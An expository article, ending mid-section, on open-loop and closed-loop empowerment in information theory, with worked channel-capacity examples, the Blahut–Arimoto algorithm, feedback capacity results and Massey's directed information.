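# Open-loop and closed-loop empowerment over several steps, and agents that decide at different speeds

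## Channel capacity and empowerment over fixed action sequences

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent could affect its own future observations by its choice of actions. The agent may be an animal, a robot or a simulated creature on a grid, since the measure requires only a set of actions, a set of observations and the probabilities connecting them. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same observation has zero empowerment, while an agent that can reliably bring about either of two outcomes, and tell them apart, has one bit.

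Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, of the University of Hertfordshire, introduced empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). They wanted a utility function (a score for how good a situation is) that would not have to be redesigned for every task and every body. They noticed that several familiar scores rise with the number of options. Othello players do well to keep many moves available, a high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates, and a person with money can do more things than a person without. Empowerment is an attempt to count options in general. Later researchers have used it to steer artificial agents that have no particular task and, as Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, as an objective for machines that assist people.

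An agent that takes ten actions before the observation used to measure its empowerment can choose all ten in advance, or it can choose each one based on what it has observed so far. Control engineers call the first open loop and the second closed loop. Open-loop empowerment came first and is much easier to compute.

### Influence as communication

The same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, modeled the agent and its surroundings as a loop unrolled in time. At step t, the world, including the agent's body, is in state Rₜ, which influences the sensor reading Sₜ. The agent chooses an action Aₜ based on that reading, and Rₜ and Aₜ together determine the probability of each next state Rₜ₊₁. An action is then a signal that the agent sends into the world, and communication theory already had a way to calculate how much of that signal returns through the sensor a little later.

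That theory goes back to Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about a random variable X before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits because its outcome is easier to predict.

Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another. With H(Y|X) for the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known,

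I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

If a witness reports a fair coin toss and is wrong one time in five, the report leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the toss, so it carries 0.28 bits.

A channel, finally, is a table p(y|x) with the probability of each output y for each input x. The mutual information between input and output depends on the table and also on how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity removes the second dependence by taking the best case, the maximum of the mutual information over all ways of choosing the input:

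C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

Suppose an agent has a left and a right button, and the device moves in the wrong direction one time in five. If the agent always presses left, the mutual information between button and movement is zero. If it presses left nine times in ten, the mutual information is 0.10 bits. If it presses each button equally often, the mutual information is 0.28 bits, the highest value possible, which is the channel's capacity.

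Capacity is also preferable because it assumes a sender with complete control over the input, which gives it a direction. Mutual information is symmetric, so a high value is no evidence about which variable influences the other. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain that the table's entries must therefore describe what happens when someone sets the action from outside, as in an experiment. Frequencies collected by watching an agent are not sufficient in general, because an action and a later observation may share a cause. For example, people who take an umbrella when the sky is dark will find that umbrellas are correlated with rain, even though carrying one has no influence on the weather.

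### The definition over n steps

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined n-step empowerment as the capacity of a channel whose input is a whole sequence of n actions and whose output is the sensor reading after the last of them:

Eₙ = max over p(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁) of I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

The maximum is taken over joint distributions of the actions, so the best distribution may put all its weight on left-left and right-right and none on left-right or right-left. This is an endpoint measure because only the final reading counts. Two routes to the same final reading are one outcome, whatever happened on the way. In their companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues remark that the whole series of readings could replace the last one, but the early grid-world experiments used only the final reading.

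The same agent can have many options in one starting state and few in another, so researchers usually compute the capacity separately for each state r, from the probabilities p(s|a,r). Averaging these probabilities over states first can give a smaller value than averaging the separate capacities, and never gives a larger one. Suppose an agent has two buttons, one that moves it left and one that moves it right, and they swap functions at random overnight. If the current setting is known, the agent has one bit of empowerment. If the probabilities are averaged over the two settings, each button leads left half the time, and the empowerment is zero. Salge and colleagues make the same point more generally, noting that empowerment can depend on the agent's ability to distinguish states in which its actions have different effects.

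The action sequences in the definition are hypothetical probes that the agent never has to carry out. The maximizing distribution describes the most informative set of trials the agent could make from its current state. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare the procedure to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" of its body while a random source selects the actions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), which keeps the open-loop definition, calls the maximizing distribution the "probing policy".

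An agent guided by empowerment behaves quite differently from its probes. It computes the empowerment of each state within reach and heads for the state with the highest. Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that seeks high empowerment climbs the hill, because many routes lead down from the summit. An agent that actually sends information into its future picks a route and descends. Ji and colleagues call what the first agent seeks potential empowerment and what the second achieves effective empowerment. The 2005 definition is of potential empowerment.

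### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world the definition collapses into something very simple. Every action sequence has exactly one outcome, so once the sequence is known no uncertainty about the final reading remains. H(S|A) is zero, and the mutual information equals H(S), the entropy of the final reading by itself. Entropy over k possible outcomes is at most log₂ k, and it reaches that value when all k are equally likely. The agent can make them equally likely: it picks one sequence for each outcome and chooses evenly among the sequences it has picked. Therefore

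Eₙ = log₂ (number of distinguishable final states that some n-step sequence reaches)

Ji and colleagues prove this formally, and Klyubin and colleagues used the rule in their first examples. Their agent is on an infinite square grid, senses its own position, and at each step moves to one of four neighbouring cells or stays put. It can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, which is 5 cells for one step, 13 for two and 61 for five. Its five-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, wherever it starts.

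An immovable box added to the grid gets in the agent's way, and the five-step value near it drops to as little as 5.86 bits, or 58 cells. If the agent can push the box and also perceives where it is, the value near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can reach the same cell with the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but can't perceive it, the value is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as with no box. The counting rule includes only distinguishable outcomes, so an effect that never shows up in the agent's sensor adds nothing to the value.

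In a walled maze of ten by ten cells, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells). At ten steps, cells with high empowerment also tended to have a short average path to the rest of the maze. Klyubin and colleagues pointed out that this correlation would fail if a predator were present.

There are usually far more action sequences than end states, because different sequences can lead to the same state, as north-then-west and west-then-north do. In *Impoverished Empowerment*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv describe an agent that has four moves and cannot stay put. Its 64 three-step sequences lead to only 16 end states, so its empowerment is 4 bits rather than the 6 bits that 64 distinct end states would give.

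### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

With noise, capacity can't be found by counting outcomes, because one sequence can lead to several outcomes and different sequences can lead to the same one. Finding the best input distribution requires a search. Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut independently developed the standard method in 1972. In *Computation of channel capacity and rate-distortion functions*, Blahut (1972) wrote the capacity as a double maximum and used that form to derive a rule for improving a vector of input probabilities. For empowerment, the method works as follows.

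1. Give each of the N possible action sequences the same probability, p(a) = 1/N.
2. Work out how likely each final reading is on average: q(s) = Σ p(a) p(s|a), summed over the sequences.
3. For each sequence compute d(a) = Σ p(s|a) ln [p(s|a)/q(s)], summed over the readings. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the outcomes of that sequence stand out from the average.
4. Multiply each p(a) by exp(d(a)), then divide all of them by their total so that they again sum to one. Sequences with distinctive outcomes gain weight and the others lose it.
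5. Recompute q and d with the new weights. The average of d(a) under these weights is the current estimate of the empowerment. Stop when it hardly changes from one round to the next; otherwise go back to step 4.

The starting distribution need not be uniform, but it must give every sequence a nonzero probability, because the algorithm updates probabilities by multiplication and a zero would stay zero. The exponential in the update must also have the same base as the logarithm. Salge and colleagues use base-2 logarithms throughout but write the update with exp. Implemented as written, the update takes steps about 1.44 times too long, and the usual convergence guarantee no longer covers it. Computing in natural logarithms and dividing the final result by ln 2 fixes this.

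The search cannot get stuck on a local peak, because for a fixed channel the mutual information is a concave function of the input probabilities. According to *Convex Optimization methods for Computing Channel Capacity* (Sinha, 2014), the error after k rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/k, or exponentially if there is only one best input. Ji and colleagues restate a standard theorem that the capacity is the minimum, over all choices of the central distribution q, of the largest divergence d(a). At any round, the capacity therefore lies between the average d(a) and the largest, which gives a check on the answer. At the optimum, every sequence in use has a d(a) equal to the capacity, and no unused sequence has a larger one.

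*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2010) shows that a uniform input distribution can understate an agent's influence. If an agent has a hundred actions, 99 of which lead to one outcome and the last to another, the mutual information under uniform choice is about 0.08 bits. The capacity is a full bit, because the agent can choose between two outcomes. In the paper's small three-state world, one state offers two distinct choices but also many ways of reaching a dead end. With five-step sequences from that state, the best input distribution yields the equivalent of 2 fully distinguishable outcomes, while the uniform one yields 1.14.

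### Why the early work fixed the sequence, and the price

Jung and colleagues explain that the main advantage of fixing all n actions beforehand is that it reduces the problem to a single step. Each sequence can be treated as one large action. With N elementary actions there are Nⁿ large ones, each with its own distribution over outcomes. Existing results for one-way channels, including the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, then apply without change.

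In 2008 Klyubin and colleagues called their measure open-loop, wrote that it selects actions "blindly", and added that a version with feedback was possible but harder to compute. Reacting to observations can raise empowerment and, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out, never lowers it. In 2013 Salge and colleagues hypothesized that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios, and left this for later work to examine. The hypothesis was reasonable for the grid worlds of the time, which were mostly deterministic, because an agent that can predict every observation learns nothing by waiting for it.

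When each sequence is treated as a single action, the number of actions grows exponentially with sequence length. Five elementary actions make 3,125 sequences of length five and almost ten million of length ten. Continuous states make the computation harder still, because Jung and colleagues have to compare the sampled outcomes of every sequence with the predictions for every other, so the work in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences.

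Open-loop empowerment is still hard to compute, even with faster computers. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) compared empowerment with two other task-free motivations on a five-by-five grid with two food sources whose contents the agent cannot see from a distance. For each combination of position, energy level and belief about the food, they listed every action sequence and ran Blahut–Arimoto, typically for about 50 rounds. The other two quantities satisfy a recursive equation, so the value of one state helps to compute the value of its neighbours. Open-loop empowerment has no such recursion, so each state needs a separate optimisation, and each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by five.

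Researchers have found ways around this, but each has a limitation. Anthony and colleagues built sequences of fifteen moves in three stages of five, keeping only sixteen representative sequences after each stage. This reduced the search from 4¹⁵ sequences, about a billion, to 33,792. The method produced interesting long sequences that led to far corners of the grid, but they no longer claimed to be computing the empowerment of a state. For continuous systems, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats the actions as small disturbances with a roughly linear effect, assumes Gaussian noise and a Gaussian input, and obtains the capacity from a textbook formula. This method is fast, but only as accurate as the linear approximation.

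### A walker with two noisy moves

This example shows how noise changes both the empowerment value and which action sequences are best for measuring it. A walker starts at 0 on a line and makes two moves of one cell each. It chooses left or right for both moves before making the first.

Without noise, the walker can end at −2, 0 or +2, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits by the counting rule. The best input distribution puts probability 1/3 on left-left and 1/3 on right-right, and splits the remaining 1/3 in any proportion between left-right and right-left, which both end at 0.

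Now let each move go the wrong way with probability 0.2, independently of the other. Left-left ends at −2 only if both moves work, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. It ends at 0 if exactly one fails and at +2 if both do. The full channel is:

| Sequence | Ends at −2 | Ends at 0 | Ends at +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left-left | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| left-right | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| right-left | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
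| right-right | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

Blahut–Arimoto starts with a weight of 0.25 on each sequence, so the walker ends at −2, 0 and +2 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The divergence from this average distribution is 0.556 bits for left-left and right-right, and 0.096 bits for the two mixed sequences. The mean divergence, 0.326 bits, is the first estimate of the capacity, and the largest, 0.556 bits, is an upper bound on it. The update raises the weights of left-left and right-right to 0.29 each and lowers those of the mixed sequences to 0.21 each, and the estimate rises to 0.360 bits. Later rounds keep shifting weight away from the mixed sequences. Their weight approaches zero without reaching it, and near the end it shrinks by a little under 5 percent of its current value per round.

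In the limit, the walker uses left-left half the time and right-right half the time. The final cell then has probabilities 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34, with an entropy of 1.584 bits. Given the sequence, 1.124 bits of uncertainty about the final cell remain. The difference, 0.46 bits, is the empowerment. The final cell varies almost as widely as in the noiseless case, where the entropy was log₂ 3, but most of the variation is now due to chance. The walker's empowerment is equivalent to a choice among about 1.4 equally likely, perfectly reliable outcomes, down from 3 in the noiseless case.

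The theorem on divergences confirms that this is the maximum. Left-left and right-right each diverge from the final average by 0.461 bits, which equals the capacity, while the mixed sequences each diverge by 0.391 bits. Moving any weight onto the mixed sequences would lower the total.

The best input leaves out left-right and right-left, the sequences that aim for the middle cell, because ending there is weak evidence of which sequence the walker chose. Left-left and right-right each end there by accident 32 percent of the time. The outer cells still separate these two sequences fairly well, but adding the mixed sequences would make left-left and right-right harder to identify. Once the probability of a wrong move falls below about 0.18, the mixed sequences have the larger divergence and the best input includes them.

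## Empowerment over policies that react to observations

The walker at the end of the last section chose both moves before making either, so it made the second as planned even when the first went the wrong way. An agent that observes its position between moves can do better. To measure how much better, we need a channel whose input specifies how the agent reacts to what it observes. We can use a policy, which is a rule that gives the next action for each history of observations and actions.

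### Choosing a whole policy

Suppose the agent picks a policy π before the first step and then follows it for n steps. The policy is now the message, and the final state of the world is the output. Policy-choice empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

Eₙ(policy) = max over p(π) of I(Π ; Rₜ₊ₙ)

The agent still commits itself in advance, but to a rule and not to particular actions.

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, proposed a measure of this kind. Its inputs are options, which are policies with a rule for when to stop. They argued that open-loop values can badly underestimate an agent's influence in a noisy world. In their example, a person who crossed a city by following a fixed sequence of steps would almost certainly walk into a car. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) also uses policies as the input, and notes that earlier definitions of empowerment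 differ on this point.

Filling in the channel's table for one policy means listing every way the observations could turn out, working out the probability of each, and adding up the probabilities of those that end in the same state. The policy then counts as one large action, as a fixed sequence did, and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm runs as before.

Policy-choice empowerment is never below the open-loop value for the same final state. A fixed sequence is a policy that ignores its observations, so any distribution over sequences is also a distribution over policies that gives all other policies zero weight. Taking the maximum over a larger set can't give a smaller result. Both values can drop if the agent's sensor blurs the final state. For deterministic worlds, *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that empowerment over observations matches empowerment over states only if the sensor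 can distinguish the final states that a best input reaches. In the examples below, the agent sees its final state exactly.

The drawback of using policies is that there are many more of them than fixed sequences. With two actions and three decisions, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 fixed sequences. If the agent also receives one of two possible observations after each step, a policy must specify one action for the first decision, one for each of the two observations that may precede the second, and one for each of the four observation histories that may precede the third. That makes seven situations with two possible actions each, so there are 2⁷ = 128 policies. The agent's own past actions add no further situations, because the policy and the past observations already determine them.

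| Decisions | Fixed sequences | Situations a policy must cover | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 128 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 2,147,483,648 |

Most of these policies are unnecessary. The count already excludes random policies, because a random policy is an average of deterministic ones and the agent does at least as well by choosing among those directly. If each observation reveals the full state of the world, a policy needs to consider only the current state and the number of steps left, because the route so far doesn't affect where the agent can still go. *Feedback Does Not Increase the Capacity of Approximately Memoryless Surjective POST Channels* (Zhang, Chen and Wang, 2026) cites a textbook result that some best input distribution always uses no more inputs than the channel has outputs. An agent with three possible final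 states therefore never needs more than three policies, though finding them is difficult.

### The walker gains little

The walker, whose moves each go the wrong way with probability 0.2, now sees which cell it is in after the first of its two moves. With two decisions and two possible observations it has eight policies. Four of them begin with a move to the left:

| Policy | Ends at −2 | Ends at 0 | Ends at +2 |
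|---|---|---|---|
| left, then left from either cell | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| left, then right from either cell | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| left, then back toward 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| left, then further away from 0 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The other four are mirror images. The first two rows ignore the observation, so they match left-left and left-right in the open-loop table. The third row is the useful new one, because the walker turns around wherever the first move has taken it and ends in the middle whenever the second move works.

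One optimal distribution over policies gives left-left and right-right a probability of about 0.395 each and splits the remaining 0.21 equally between the turn-back policy and its mirror image. The final cell is then −2, 0 or +2 with probabilities 0.29, 0.42 and 0.29, which gives an entropy of 1.56 bits. Once the policy is known, 1.07 bits of uncertainty remain on average, so policy-choice empowerment is 0.49 bits, compared with 0.46 for fixed sequences. The outcome distribution of each policy in use diverges from the overall outcome distribution by 0.491 bits, and that of each unused policy by 0.38 bits or less, which confirms that 0.49 bits is the maximum.

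Reacting to observations makes only the middle cell easier to reach. The probability of hitting it on purpose rises from 0.68 to 0.80, which is enough to make it useful as a third message, though the best open-loop input leaves it out. The outer cells are no easier to reach. To end at −2, the walker must move left twice, so if it sees itself at +1 with one move remaining, it can no longer get there.

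### A crossing where fixed sequences almost always fail

*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026), a paper on planning, describes a short route in which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. A planner that evaluates fixed sequences scores "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" separately, and each may fail. The route is attractive because the agent can enter and then take whichever passage is open, but no fixed sequence can express that plan.

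A chain of such choices can make the gap between the two kinds of empowerment arbitrarily large. Suppose an agent crosses a river in n steps. At each step it chooses between two stones, only one of which will hold its weight. A fair coin decides which, independently for each pair. The agent can see which stone holds only when it stands directly in front of the pair, and it starts on a path from which it can't yet see the first pair. If it steps on the wrong stone, it falls into the water and stays there permanently. If it gets across, it can enter any one of eight rooms on the far bank.

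An agent that must fix its sequence before it sets out has to guess every stone. Whatever stones it chooses, it gets across with probability 1/2ⁿ. If it does, its final state reveals which of the eight rooms it chose, which is worth log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If it doesn't, the final state is the water, which reveals nothing, because every sequence is equally likely to end there. The open-loop empowerment is therefore

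3 × 1/2ⁿ = 3/2ⁿ bits

For three steps that is 0.375 bits, and for ten steps 0.003 bits.

An agent that reacts to its observations can take the sound stone each time and reach any room it chooses, or it can deliberately step into the water. It can bring about each of these nine outcomes with certainty, so its policy-choice empowerment is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, however wide the river is. Nine policies are enough to achieve this, one for each room and one for the water.

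| Steps in the crossing | Fixed sequence | Reacting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 bits | 3.17 bits |
| 2 | 0.75 bits | 3.17 bits |
| 3 | 0.375 bits | 3.17 bits |
| 10 | 0.003 bits | 3.17 bits |

Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, separates context, which is information an agent has before it begins to act, from feedback, which arrives while it is acting. If the agent could see the first pair of stones from where it starts, that pair would be context, and only the later pairs would be feedback. The agent could then use the first pair to choose even a fixed sequence of actions, and the open-loop value would double to 3/2ⁿ⁻¹ bits.

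Feedback adds little to the walker's empowerment, but nearly all of the agent's empowerment in a long crossing depends on it. An agent that chose where to go by open-loop empowerment would avoid the river because almost anywhere else would look better, even though it could cross safely every time.

### When reacting adds nothing

With a one-step horizon, the agent makes its only decision before any new observation arrives, so each policy is a single action and open-loop and closed-loop empowerment are identical.

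In a deterministic world with a known starting state, open-loop and closed-loop empowerment are equal at every horizon. A policy may contain many instructions of the form "if you see this, do that", but only one history of observations can occur under it. The actions along that history form a fixed sequence that leads to the same final state. Policies therefore reach the same final states as sequences, and both values equal the logarithm of the number of those states. The argument applies only to endpoint measures and requires a known starting state. If an immovable box sits in one of two places and the agent can't tell which, the agent can't predict its world even if every movement follows fixed rules, and looking along the way may be useful.

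Observations also have to arrive in time. Suppose the stones in the crossing all look alike and the agent discovers whether a stone is sound only by stepping on it. It still receives a perfectly accurate observation after every step. But if the stone was unsound, the agent is already in the water, and if it was sound, the agent has learned nothing about the next pair. For three steps, the value falls back to 0.375 bits.

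An agent cannot correct for noise in its last move. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, define the control loss as the uncertainty about an action's outcome that remains even if the controller knows the current state exactly and chooses the best action for it. They prove that this loss is at most the entropy of the noise in that step. For the walker's second move, the loss is the full entropy of the noise, 0.72 bits. An observation between the two moves cannot lower it, because the coin that decides whether the second move works has not been tossed yet.

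The crossing has no such loss, because its only randomness is whether each stone holds, and that is already settled when the agent arrives at a pair of stones. Reacting therefore restores the entire 3.17 bits at the crossing, but only 0.03 bits for the walker.

### Feedback in communication channels

Information theorists studied a similar question long before anyone defined empowerment. In 1956 Shannon proved that feedback does not increase the capacity of a discrete memoryless channel, one in which each output depends only on the current input. A sender who learns what the receiver got can't send more bits per use in the long run than one who never finds out. Earlier uses of the channel don't change the probability of each output given the input, so the sender can't raise the rate by adapting its inputs to the past. Feedback can still make the coding simpler, as Capdepuy notes.

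The walker gains from looking between moves, even though its moves are independent of each other, because the endpoint measure keeps only the final cell. A left move followed by a right one looks the same as a right move followed by a left one, so the walker loses information, and it recovers a little of it by reacting. A path measure instead counts every distinguishable sequence of states. Someone who watches both moves sees two separate uses of a memoryless channel, each with a capacity of 0.28 bits. The total is 0.56 bits, and looking between the moves adds nothing to it, as Shannon's theorem would suggest.

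Most worlds are not memoryless even for someone who watches the whole path, because the effect of an action depends on the state in which the agent takes it. Permuter, Asnani and Weissman (2013), in *Capacity of a POST Channel with and without Feedback*, studied a simple case in which the previous output is the channel's state and determines how the next input affects the next output. An agent that always sees the full state of its world has a channel of this type, since the next state depends on its action and on the state it has just observed. The capacities they computed are averages per step over an unlimited run and count every output, so they apply to path measures but not directly to endpoint measures.

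Their simplest example has two symbols. Repeating the symbol that came out last always works, while trying to switch to the other fails half the time. They had expected feedback to help because it helps in a similar channel, where a fresh coin toss at each step decides which symbol is reliable and the receiver sees the toss. That channel's capacity is 0.3111 bits per step without feedback and 0.3219 bits with it. When the previous output replaces the coin toss, the capacity is 0.3219 bits per step with or without feedback.

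In their proof, Permuter and colleagues first derived the statistics of the output when a sender makes the best use of feedback. They then constructed an input without feedback that produces an output with the same statistics, and showed that this match guarantees equal capacities. The input without feedback is more complicated, since each symbol depends on all the earlier ones.

With more symbols, feedback can help. Permuter and colleagues built a channel in which the sender has m symbols that each get through half the time. After a failure, the sender should use the next step for a special recovery symbol, and a sender with feedback knows when to do this. With m = 4, the capacity is 1.00 bits per step with feedback and at most 0.98 without. With m = 1,024, it is 3.38 bits with feedback and at most 2.78 without. They attribute the contrast with two-symbol channels to how much the best choice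 of input varies between states. With only two symbols, the best choice always uses each symbol between about 37 and 63 percent of the time, so the best choices for the two states are always similar. With many symbols, the best choices for different states can have almost nothing in common.

Zhang and colleagues showed that the two-symbol result does not depend on symmetry. If the effect of each input varies only slightly with the previous output, and there are at least as many inputs as outputs, feedback adds nothing in almost all cases. Memory alone is therefore not enough to make reacting worthwhile on a path measure. In the river crossing, the effect of a step depends as strongly as possible on the state, because the step that is safe in front of one pair of stones is fatal in front of another.

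### How much an observation can be worth

Control theory offers a limit on the benefit of feedback in terms of the information it supplies. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, consider a controller that tries to make the state of a system less uncertain. Let X be the state before the controller acts and X′ the state afterwards. The entropy reduction is ΔH = H(X) − H(X′). If C is the controller's choice of action, then

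ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

Each bit of information the controller gathers about the system lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy than it could have removed without observing the system. Their example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, a controller that can't see the state can't reduce the entropy. One that can see it flips the 1s and leaves the 0s, so the system always ends at 0. It has used one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy, which is the most the limit allows.

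In their longer paper, Touchette and Lloyd take the open-loop term to be the largest entropy reduction that open-loop control can achieve from any starting distribution, not only the current one. Compared with open-loop control from the same start, one bit of information can lower the entropy by more than one extra bit. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four slots. One lever moves it to slot 1 if it was in slot 1 or 2, and otherwise moves it from slot 3 to 2 or from slot 4 to 3. A second lever moves it to slot 1 if it was in slot 3 or 4, and otherwise moves it from slot 1 to 2 or from slot 2 to 3. A blind controller can lower the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. A controller that knows which half the ball is in can always send it to slot 1, so one bit of information lowers the final entropy by a further 1.5 bits, to zero. The bound still holds, because even a blind controller can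 remove a full bit if the ball is known from the start to be in slot 1 or 2.

The bound also covers only a single control action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions an analogous result for the physical entropy of a system under repeated control. For Shannon entropy over several steps, *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the known extension very weak. The extension guarantees only that some strategy stays within the sum of the bits gathered at each step. Other strategies may exceed that sum because it leaves out correlations between earlier measurements and the current action.

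Capdepuy found some evidence that empowerment obeys a similar rule, with each observed bit adding at most one bit. In a simulated grid world, an agent could base its next action on a compressed memory of its last action and sensor reading. Its one-step empowerment was 0.25 bits without the memory and 0.69 bits with a memory that captured about 2 bits. Across memories of different sizes, the gain grew almost in proportion to the information captured and seemed never to exceed it. Capdepuy suggested testing the relationship in other scenarios.

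The stone crossing is a counterexample. With a single pair of stones, the agent observes one bit, and its empowerment rises by 1.67 bits, from 1.5 to 3.17. Capdepuy distinguishes two benefits of knowing the state that help to explain the excess: the agent can better interpret the outcome of its action, and it can choose an action that suits the state. Suppose the agent chose its stone and room blindly and learned only afterwards which stone had been sound. Even landing in the water would then reveal which stone it had chosen, and its empowerment would be 2.5 bits, one more than the original 1.5. Capdepuy proved that this part of the gain can't exceed the information captured about the state. The other 0.67 bits come from choosing the right stone, and that part has no such limit. With 1,024 rooms on the far bank instead of eight, observing one pair of stones would raise the agent's empowerment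 from 5 bits to 10.

The crossing nevertheless satisfies Touchette and Lloyd's inequality. An agent that wants to reach one particular room, with one pair of stones in the way, has one bit of uncertainty about where it will end up if it can't look. One bit of observation removes that one bit of entropy. Entropy reduction measures how reliably a controller can bring about a single outcome. Empowerment measures how many different outcomes an agent can choose between, and a single observation that gets the agent past an obstacle makes every choice beyond it available.

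## Directed information: separating the agent's influence from its reactions

Once actions respond to observations, the information the two share is no longer evidence of influence, because it may only reflect the agent's reactions. Closed-loop empowerment therefore can't be measured as the information shared between individual actions and observations, as open-loop empowerment is, even though that would be simpler than working with policies, whose number grows very quickly with the horizon.

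### An agent that copies a coin toss

An agent sees a coin land and raises its left hand for heads or its right hand for tails. The raised hand reveals the side of the coin, so the agent's action and its observation share one bit of mutual information. If the agent copies ten tosses, the mutual information is ten bits, but in both cases the agent has influenced nothing. A version of empowerment that maximized this mutual information over policies would give a high score to any place with a random-number generator whose output the agent could repeat.

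*Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), which studies how much interactive systems leak about secrets, explains that mutual information fails here because it measures correlation, which feedback also creates. The open-loop definition avoids this problem because the agent fixes its actions before there is anything to copy.

### Massey's definition

James Massey defined a replacement, directed information, in 1990. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) traces the measure's origins to Marko's work in the 1960s and describes its main use as finding the capacity of channels with feedback and memory.

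Number the steps so that observation Sₜ comes right after action Aₜ. The directed information from n actions to n observations is

I(A₁…Aₙ → S₁…Sₙ) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ ; Sₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to n

The term for t = 1 is I(A₁;S₁), the information that the first action carries about the observation right after it. The term for t = 2 is I(A₁,A₂;S₂|S₁), the information that the first two actions together carry about the second observation when the first observation is already known. Later terms follow the same pattern. Each includes the delayed effects of earlier actions and leaves out whatever the earlier observations already reveal.

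Ordinary mutual information expands into almost the same sum:

I(A₁…Aₙ ; S₁…Sₙ) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁)

The only difference is that every term now contains all n actions, including those after Sₜ. A later action can't influence Sₜ, but the agent can choose that action to copy Sₜ.

Suppose the coin lands at step 1 and stays in view, and the agent copies it at step 2. The term for step 1 is zero, because the agent's first action has no effect on the toss. The term for step 2 is also zero, because S₁ already determines S₂. The directed information is therefore zero, while the mutual information is one bit.

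The missing bit flows in the other direction, from the observations to the actions. The directed information in that direction is

I(S₁…Sₙ → A₁…Aₙ) = Σ I(S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁ ; Aₜ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁), summed over t = 2 to n

Here the sum stops at Sₜ₋₁ because the agent has not yet seen Sₜ when it chooses Aₜ. Massey and Massey proved in 2005 that the two directions add up to the mutual information. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) call this result a conservation law in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. It holds because, when the actions and observations are listed in the order they occur, the mutual information between the two lists is the sum of what each new entry adds. Each new action adds whatever it reveals about the observations so far, which is one term of the flow from observations to actions. Each new observation adds whatever the actions so far reveal about it, which is one term of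 the flow from actions to observations.

It follows that directed information never exceeds mutual information, and that the two are equal if the agent ignores its observations.

Directed information is also zero for any agent that follows a single deterministic policy. Its past observations determine its next action, so an observer who knows the policy learns nothing new from seeing the action. An agent that always walks straight to the exit may strongly affect where it ends up, but it sends no information because it never does anything else. Empowerment avoids this problem by maximizing over policies, including random ones. These policies can depend only on the recorded past and the agent's own randomness, which also rules out hidden common causes, like the dark sky behind both umbrellas and rain.

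### Capdepuy's four uses of a two-step channel

Capdepuy brought directed information into the study of empowerment. The thesis also credits Klyubin with an equivalent quantity, which Klyubin found without knowing of Massey's work. Klyubin had added an external variable, Z, as the source of the information that the agent injects into the world.

Capdepuy starts from an agent that takes two actions and counts only the final state, S₂. The agent can use this channel in four ways, depending on what its second action may take into account:

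| Use | The second action may depend on | Information counted |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop, independent actions | nothing | I(A₁;S₂) + I(A₂;S₂) |
| Open loop, action sequences | A₁ | I(A₁;S₂) + I(A₂;S₂ given A₁) |
| Closed loop, independent actions | S₁ | I(A₁;S₂) + I(A₂;S₂ given S₁) |
| Closed loop, action sequences | A₁ and S₁ | I(A₁;S₂) + I(A₂;S₂ given A₁ and S₁) |

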